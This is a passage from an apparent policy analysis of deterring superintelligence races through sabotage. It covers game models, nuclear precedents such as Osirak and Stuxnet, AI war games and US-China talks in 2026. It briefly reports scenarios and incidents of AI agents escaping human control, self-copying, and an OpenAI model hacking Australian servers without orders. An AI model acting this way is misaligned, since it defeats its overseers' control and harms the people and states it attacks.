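The last row is a precise version of the RAND objection that a state loses as much by stopping as by being attacked. For a threat to deter, carrying it out has to leave the state worse off than stopping would, either by destroying expensive hardware or by punishing the state in some other way. A reward for restraint, such as a share in the benefits of AI, has a similar effect because it raises R.

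A 35% threat is harder to make than it may sound, because q combines several uncertain steps. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project, a 70% chance of deciding to act and a 70% chance of succeeding, q is only about 39%. The state also has to believe these figures. R is based on the assumption that the rival is holding back too. If the state suspects the rival of cheating and values restraint at only 0.3, q must be more than 61% when C and m are both 0.

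### How much delay sabotage would bring

Sabotage can cause delay even when the threat of it doesn't deter anyone. Suppose a state keeps trying to build superintelligence, rivals have an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, and each stopped attempt sets the state back nine months. On average, rivals will stop four attempts before one succeeds, which gives an expected delay of 36 months.

The delay can differ widely from that average. The first attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, in which case there is no delay at all. The chance that at least one of the first five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so a government that planned on having three years would often have much less.

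The delay also shrinks if the state learns from each attack. Suppose the chance of stopping an attempt falls from 80% on the first to 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero. The expected delay is then less than 14 months. If better backups also cut the delay from each stopped attempt to three months, the expected total is about four and a half months.

A delay lowers the risk of losing control only if superintelligence is safer when it arrives. Suppose the risk starts at 15% and research reduces it by two percentage points a year. A delay of 36 months then lowers it to 9%, and a delay of 14 months to a little under 13%. If researchers make no progress, the risk stays at 15% however long the delay.

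Sabotage could also start a war. If each successful attack had a 2% chance of doing so, the series of attacks behind that 36-month average would have about a 7% chance. That is slightly more than the six percentage points by which the attacks would reduce the risk of losing control. The trade might be good if losing control meant extinction and the war were small, but terrible if the war were nuclear.

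Delaney frames the choice in much the same way, comparing a standoff that ends in nuclear war, one that leads to a long joint slowdown, and a race that the United States wins alone. The value of the slowdown depends on the chance of solving alignment in the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. People who agree about how well sabotage works can still disagree about whether it is worth it if they estimate those two quantities differently.

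### What the equations cannot settle

Over a wide range of payoffs, many of these models have two stable outcomes, one in which states show restraint and one in which they race. The models don't show which one governments would reach, because that depends on what each expects the other to do. Those expectations depend on diplomacy, spying and history, which the models don't include.

Nobody has measured the payoffs either. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, doubling the technological uncertainty cuts the lower threshold for C from 1.6 to 0.8. If C were about 1, that change alone would turn an unavoidable race into one that trust could prevent. Experts can't say whether superintelligence is possible, so they are unlikely to agree on a number for how much luck would determine who built it.

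A state is also not a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president has to win elections, which can reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way. If one government feared a catastrophe and the other thought it was science fiction, the first might hold back and the second might not.

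People don't always choose the best reply, even in a simple game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates which strategies are stable when players must either always develop safely or always develop unsafely. Only unsafe development is stable if the maximum risk is below about 52%, and only safe development is stable if it is above about 92%. Between those figures, both are stable. But in the experiment, falling behind led players to take more risks, and successful sabotage would put a state in that position.

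## What past crises and war games suggest

Governments have sabotaged and bombed rivals' weapons programmes, and some of these cases are documented well enough to show what the target did next. They are useful comparisons because rivals can stop a nuclear programme, like a superintelligence project, only before it succeeds. The attacks mostly delayed the programmes by a few months to a few years, and the targets often responded by hiding their work better.

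### Why nobody bombed China's nuclear sites

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger, and his officials studied ways to stop its nuclear programme, including sabotage and air strikes. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept an American attack on it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

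Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because China would know that the United States could destroy it. He also doubted that an attack would have lasting results, because the Americans might not have found every site and the Chinese could rebuild the ones they lost. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. But if the two countries ended up fighting for some other reason, the advisers would look closely at bombing the nuclear sites. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium.

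The Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border. Over lunch, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. The United States opposed it, and the Soviet Union did not attack. China had taken such dangers seriously for years. It moved much of its military industry to remote inland provinces and spent about seventeen years digging a plutonium plant into a mountain near Chongqing, which it abandoned unfinished in 1984. China kept building nuclear weapons during these years.

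Neither superpower attacked China before its first nuclear test in 1964, although both feared a Chinese bomb and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. This counts against the prediction that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to a dangerous technology. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would be a much greater threat. Robert Johnson was able to recommend patience because he expected American deterrence to work just as well after the Chinese test. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to make its own deterrent useless would not have that reason to wait.

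### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had sold to Iraq, before it started up. Milder measures had already failed. In 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor that were still in France, and Iran bombed the site in 1980. Iraq and its French suppliers repaired the damage both times.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor after the Israeli strike, but scholars disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi documents and interviews with the country's scientists, concluded in 2011 that the weapons programme had lacked direction until the attack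 led Saddam Hussein to commit to it. By one insider's account, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq switched to enriching uranium in secret, partly with a method from the Manhattan Project that Western intelligence agencies weren't looking for. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991.

Defenders of the strike answer that even a poor reactor would have given Saddam a second route to the bomb, and that ten years later he still had no bomb. They and the critics may both be right, since the strike closed one route and led Iraq to put much more effort into another. The 1991 war and the inspections after it ended the programme.

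Israel had more success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria. It said nothing in public, which let Syria's president avoid retaliating without looking weak. Syria isn't known to have rebuilt the reactor.

Both reactors depended on foreign help, and neither owner could easily get another. Sabotaging an AI project would do similarly lasting damage only if the project couldn't replace what it lost. A Chinese company that depended on scarce imported chips might need years to replace a large data centre, while an American company could probably do so sooner. The trained model might survive, because its owner can keep copies in several places.

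If a government reacted to AI sabotage as Saddam Hussein reacted to the bombing of the Osirak reactor, it would put more people and money into the project, let fewer outsiders see it, and choose methods that rivals didn't expect. The sabotage might still delay superintelligence, but the project that built it would probably be harder to check for safety.

### From Stuxnet to the bombing of Iran

Most experts believe the United States and Israel wrote the Stuxnet computer worm. It made Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 and early 2010. Its engineers apparently suspected faulty parts or their own mistakes, so the sabotage couldn't have worked as a warning.

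Officials in the Obama administration privately estimated that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Others thought the delay was much shorter. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who studied the inspectors' data, argued in 2013 that Iran's ability to enrich uranium had grown during the attack, and that finding the worm had helped Iran fix its weaknesses. By then Iran had installed roughly twice as many centrifuges as before the sabotage.

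An agreement in 2015 achieved more. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor the rest. The time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, which partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that pressure can lead to inspections. But the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

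Further sabotage then seems to have made Iran hurry. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than ever before.

In June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, American bombers and missiles hit Iran's three main nuclear sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. A leaked early assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

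All these estimates depended on what Iran had left. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not verify where the uranium was after the strikes, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with them. The strikes damaged the programme but left outsiders knowing less about it. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

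A delay of up to two years could be more valuable in AI than in a decades-old nuclear programme, because safety research might achieve a lot in that time. But as in Iran, a short delay can commit the attacker to further attacks. A government that bombs a project and can no longer monitor it has to decide, with worse information than before, whether to bomb it again.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

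On 1 March 2026, soon after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The data-centre consultancy Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

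*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages at banks and payment services. Customers also lost access to ride-sharing and food-delivery apps. Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones so that one can fail without taking down the others, but the drones disabled two of them on the same day.

Iran said it hit Amazon deliberately, and its state media said the Bahrain site supported the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its work. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

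These attacks show that a government will treat a commercial data centre as a military target, and that it can disable one with drones, which are much cheaper than the buildings they hit. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that such sites are vulnerable, at least when they are within an enemy's reach and lack strong air defences. Their advice to build data centres away from cities also looks sensible, although distance wouldn't have helped the banks that relied on the ones attacked.

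But the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would start a conflict to stop an AI project. Iran was already under heavy bombardment and had less to lose from further escalation. Being already at war also mattered to American officials in 1964, who refused to start a war over China's nuclear sites but were willing to consider bombing them if one had already begun. The sites Iran hit ran everyday services in two small countries without nuclear weapons, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to prevent a superintelligence.

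### When leaders choose to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines whether a race to AGI would tempt states to go to war. It sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely and applies them to AI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

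MAIM can deter only leaders who take superintelligence seriously, but those leaders are also the most likely to start a preventive war. This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn governments about superintelligence. Experts disagree about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the estimates and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

The historical cases suggest that believing in a threat isn't enough to make a state attack. Kennedy saw China's nuclear programme as a threat but didn't attack it. The countries whose nuclear sites were attacked, Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons, and their attackers already regarded them as enemies and expected to escape serious consequences. An American or Chinese superintelligence project would be backed by a nuclear arsenal, and no state has bombed the nuclear-weapons programme of a country that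 could respond in kind.

The closest recent case is probably Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, which destroyed several Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Russia didn't respond with a nuclear strike, so a nuclear power may tolerate more than its official policy implies. But this attack, too, took place during a war.

A state might also attack after winning the race. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another RAND paper, raises the question of how a country with the first AGI would respond when others challenged its dominance. The United States faced a similar choice between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force, but President Truman didn't, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

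Truman's restraint is mildly reassuring about what a winner might do. But his advantage was far from decisive. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. A government that expected a quick and safe victory might be less restrained.

### A treaty that preserved vulnerability

The most direct precedent for states leaving something open to attack is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptor missiles each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. Neither country could shield its whole population from nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest note that the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

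The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each country checked on the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The delay did little harm, because one radar couldn't protect a country and building a full defence would have taken many more years. If AI systems went through recursive self-improvement in months, states would have much less time to settle such a dispute.

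Both countries also gave up fairly little by staying vulnerable. Missile defences worked badly then, and an attacker could overwhelm them with extra warheads for less than the defences cost. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and shut it down within months. A promise to leave an AI project exposed to attack would put at risk something its owner valued far more than missile defences, and satellites couldn't detect secret improvements to the project's computer security.

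The treaty was meant to make using nuclear weapons less tempting, but it did not slow their buildup. Both countries kept adding warheads into the 1980s. Similarly, an agreement between two governments not to defend their data centres might not slow AI development if it set no limit on the AI systems run inside them.

### War games about a race to advanced AI

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a project close to superintelligence, so researchers ask people to act out the decision. The most extensive record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere developed to teach AI risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

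Eight to twelve people usually take part in the game, divided into four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on. It can do this in secret, and it commits before it knows the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice. The most advanced AI in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI.

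In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. It might, for example, launch a cyberattack on the leading company's research while trying to steal the technology. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories. A few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. These results support the prediction that states would be willing to sabotage a rival, and they made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI.

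The attacks rarely seem to have made anyone safer. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers and caused safety work to be lost. The confusion also gave the survivors a strong incentive to deploy their AI quickly. Cutting off chip supplies slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

Deterrence isn't among the twelve recurring patterns the facilitators identified. The losing side usually attacked when the leader was about to finish, which was too late for threats to work. This may be partly because players could act in secret and had no agreed red lines or escalation ladder of the kind Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. The facilitators found that building up cyber forces tended to be more destabilising than building up armies, because players could do it in secret and felt that using cyber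 weapons broke fewer rules. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to missiles for a similar reason.

Players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the dangers. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of them worked on AI development or policy or were training to do so.

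Players in war games sometimes escalate quickly. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The games ended best after years of building trust and an agreement with strong verification. The facilitators came to think that such an agreement also had to guarantee each government's survival, whoever finished first, which is close to what Patell and Guest propose. Even then, a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

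These results partly reflect the rules. Companies usually raced ahead, but the game was designed so that they would unless governments intervened. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, judged the outcomes and then wrote the paper. They had recorded what happened in only 17 of the games, and they say attacks happened in "quite a few" without giving a number. Five games were played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry about AI more than most people do. The refusal to delay is harder to explain away, because the facilitators directly offered players that choice and these players should have been more willing than most to take it.

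### Exercises for American and European officials

RAND runs shorter exercises in which players advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race with China. American spies learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

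The players' advice depended on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also took aggressive options more seriously, even if those options made a crisis with China more dangerous. This is what one would expect from Katzke and Futerman's argument, and it suggests that a president's choice could depend heavily on which advisers the president consulted.

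*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run four times with a total of 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former government officials. The scenario begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and robots has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators blame AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world.

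Before they knew the cause of the attack, players found that their best options conflicted. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped, they wanted to work with China immediately to shut down networks and stop the agent from spreading. Many players also doubted that the United States had the means to contain the agents.

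In a standoff between states, sabotage and loss of control could look alike from the outside. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first whose AI agents had broken in. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can disable a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur. But a government that expected China to sabotage its AI projects would naturally suspect China if one went wrong, and might spend the first days of a real loss of control responding to suspected sabotage.

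Countries may cooperate too late in a crisis even when they all want to. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that players needed other countries' help but negotiated too slowly to keep up with the crisis. Their governments also depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. A foreign government deciding whether to sabotage a project would probably know even less.

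In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, organised a simulation of an AI arms race with China in the White House Situation Room. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, it covered trade wars, armed conflict and the possible arrival of AGI. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether American officials chose to attack during the exercise.

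RAND designed its exercises to find out what officials would need to know and prepare, not to count how often players chose each option. Nobody in the loss-of-control exercise played the Chinese government, so players had to guess how China would react. They also had only two hours and faced no consequences for being wrong. People may be more willing to start an imaginary war than a real one. But the exercise could also understate their willingness, because it can't reproduce the fear a real president would feel.

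Researchers who study nuclear war also rely on games, because they have no nuclear wars between states to observe. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a game called Tantalus that tests whether threats deter cyberattacks. Each player chooses an action before hearing the other players' threats, so researchers can compare what players meant to do with what they do after being threatened. A version in which players decided whether to start an intelligence recursion would test the main claim behind MAIM more directly than Intelligence Rising does.

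## What governments and companies have done so far

Players in a war game lose nothing real by escalating, so it helps to look at real behavior too. Between March 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, and early December 2026, the United States and China began official talks on AI, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and OpenAI twice paused some of its work. Some of these steps slowed AI development, but there is no public sign that anyone held back for fear that a rival would sabotage their project.

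### Talks about "super intelligence"

President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The article also quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November.

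Despite its name, the dialogue may not cover systems vastly better than humans. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House says China agreed to the term. The officials could therefore spend all their time on chatbots and hacking tools.

Both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

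Such a channel could be very useful if an AI system attacked another country without orders. During Xi's visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert sees this as the first sign that AI could commit hostile acts without a political decision. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect Washington of ordering the attack, but China might have in the same position. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rival powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Players in RAND's loss-of-control exercise also couldn't tell a Chinese attack from an escaped AI.

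The channel would also be useful in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because a state that had disabled a rival's data centre could use it to explain that the attack was a limited response to a dangerous project. Neither government has publicly described the channel in this way, and it does not require either country to develop AI more slowly.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen and what they wrote down

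Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's written account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said the two had discussed superintelligence, which he didn't define, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

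A day later, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific promise. He said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

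| Point | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments | Chinese foreign ministry statement in May, White House fact sheet in September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Official announcements in September |
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi | China's written account of the November talks |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Spoken, without details |
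| Humans must be involved in military decisions | Bessent | Television interview |

Even Bessent's wording can be read in different ways, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the second version, an army could let drones choose their own targets in a small battle.

These promises don't restrict AI research, so a country could keep all of them and still start an intelligence recursion. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. He wanted American companies to keep their lead, which he considered the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's blunter slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that America is ahead of China and will stay there. The two governments were trying to avoid an accidental war while continuing to compete.

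### How China views loss of control

Some Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. Such a leap resembles the intelligence explosion that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

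The idea has since reached the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and he repeated this to Trump in November. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

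China has also started to make rules in response to these worries. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards let developers hire outsiders to assess a model's safety. These measures might have helped with incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they govern how companies build and run their products and don't limit how capable an AI system may become.

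Chinese officials also fear American AI. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for China to strengthen its own AI security, instead of making the threats against the companies that Hendrycks and Khoja would expect such fear to produce.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

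Rendall and colleagues think that China isn't obviously racing. Its leaders don't talk in public as though they were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it, but others may be exaggerating, since technology companies do much of the lobbying and benefit if US officials think the country is in a race.

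Public statements are weak evidence of whether a government is racing to build superintelligence, because a government that was racing might well hide it. China's chip purchases may be better evidence. The United States allows Chinese companies to buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence, but Bessent said in November that they had ordered few. If China's government thought a lead of a few months would decide who dominated the world, it would presumably want them to buy as many as they could.

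Bessent's explanation was that China wanted to build up its chip industry. That would make sense if China expected a long contest and didn't want its rival to be able to cut off its supplies. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). These moves look more like a plan to compete for decades than a rush to build superintelligence.

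Individual Chinese companies may have different plans from their government. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to train itself, which would be a step towards recursive self-improvement whether or not Beijing had ordered it. The evidence is against a crash programme led by the Chinese state, but it doesn't show that China would stay behind if it could catch up. American behaviour is inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do.

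### Chip controls as a way to delay a rival

American controls on advanced chips are the clearest example of one government slowing another's AI. Chinese companies had got round earlier limits by renting computing power in other countries. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips.

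Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in a November report by The Business Times. That implies a present gap of about six months. Moonshot's progress might slow by less than the estimate suggests, because it could make a bigger improvement with each release or find more efficient methods. The estimate also comes from people who may want the rule relaxed.

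Chip controls delay AI by denying companies the hardware they need to train models, not by deterrence. If the United States threatened to sabotage any Chinese intelligence recursion, China could avoid the damage by not starting one. A Chinese company can't avoid the chip rule by being cautious, because the rule applies to cautious and reckless companies alike. The rule also works whether or not anyone in Beijing takes superintelligence seriously.

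US chip controls could become part of a deterrent if Washington made them conditional. It would have to leave China some access to chips, so that it could threaten to cut off that access if a Chinese company handed its research over to AI. This threat would be much more credible than a threat of missile strikes, because the United States has already restricted chips and doing so is unlikely to start a war.

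Slowing Moonshot with chip controls also won't delay superintelligence if the United States would build it first anyway. The controls give American companies more time to stop for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but don't require them to stop. They might speed up China's own chip industry too. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further limits will push the country towards self-sufficiency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the same worry in Washington, along with a fear that smugglers will supply the chips instead.

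If China became self-sufficient in chips, a later standoff would be harder to manage. When a Chinese company rents chips in another country, the owner of the data centre can see roughly how much computing the company uses and can cut off its access. If the company moves the same work to Chinese chips at home, the United States can no longer monitor or stop it. The rule may therefore bring a delay now but deprive Washington of information it would need to enforce any red line.

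American officials have begun to restrict models as well as chips. The OECD's machine-written summary *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such controls may keep a model away from foreign users, but Anthropic can still improve it.

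The chip rule also put some strain on the talks. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts thought it was one of several problems that could test the thaw between the two countries. The meeting went ahead, so China evidently didn't consider the rule a reason to stop talking.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September, CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that a mistake involving AI nearly led the American military to use force against a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

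The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo list, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. The claim about the cargo was entirely false, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

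In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published by The Intercept on 28 September, Biddle (2026) argues that the technology industry is so absorbed by imaginary doomsdays that it ignores real ones. In the episode, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and people believed it. This wasn't a loss of control, because the chatbot had no known aims of its own and attacked nobody.

It is hard to say how close the two countries came to war. Boarding a cargo ship is a serious act, but China might have protested and demanded compensation instead of shooting. The sources who told CNN about the episode may also have wanted to stress the danger. Still, bad intelligence about a secret weapons programme almost led one nuclear power to use force against another's ship.

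A government that wanted to stop a rival's superintelligence would have to rely on similar evidence. It would have to infer what was happening inside a distant building from incomplete information, and it would probably use AI to analyze that information. Checking a ship's cargo is much easier than checking whether an AI system is designing its successor. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify a war. But the ship episode suggests that officials may start planning an attack without waiting for reliable intelligence, at least during a war and against a small target.

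It also shows how little the Shenzhen promise might achieve. Humans were in charge from beginning to end, with an analyst asking the question and officers planning the operation, but this didn't prevent the mistake. People did catch it in time, but only because somebody had a chance to check. If an intelligence recursion seemed to be weeks from producing a superintelligence, officials would feel much more pressure to act before they had finished checking.

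### Calls to slow down

Some of the strongest demands for restraint have come from people who build AI. By August 2026, more than 1,300 AI workers had called on the United States to slow AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace, and the company wants independent monitors to work inside AI companies.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Biddle quotes Evan Hubinger, another researcher who has worked at Anthropic, as agreeing and putting the chance of human extinction above 10%. These researchers were afraid of their own technology, and nothing in their public statements suggests that they feared a Chinese attack on their data centres.

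The replies were mostly about China. People inside and outside the Trump administration asked the AI workers "What about China?" because they feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months. Trump dismissed the warnings for a similar reason. In Beijing, the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. Both sides therefore suspected that a slowdown would help the other, as one would expect in a coordination game between rivals who don't trust each other.

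A bill in the US House of Representatives would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause in advanced AI development. If Congress passed the ban and enforced it, domestic law and public fear would restrain American AI development without a foreign threat, although opponents would bring up China.

### OpenAI's pauses

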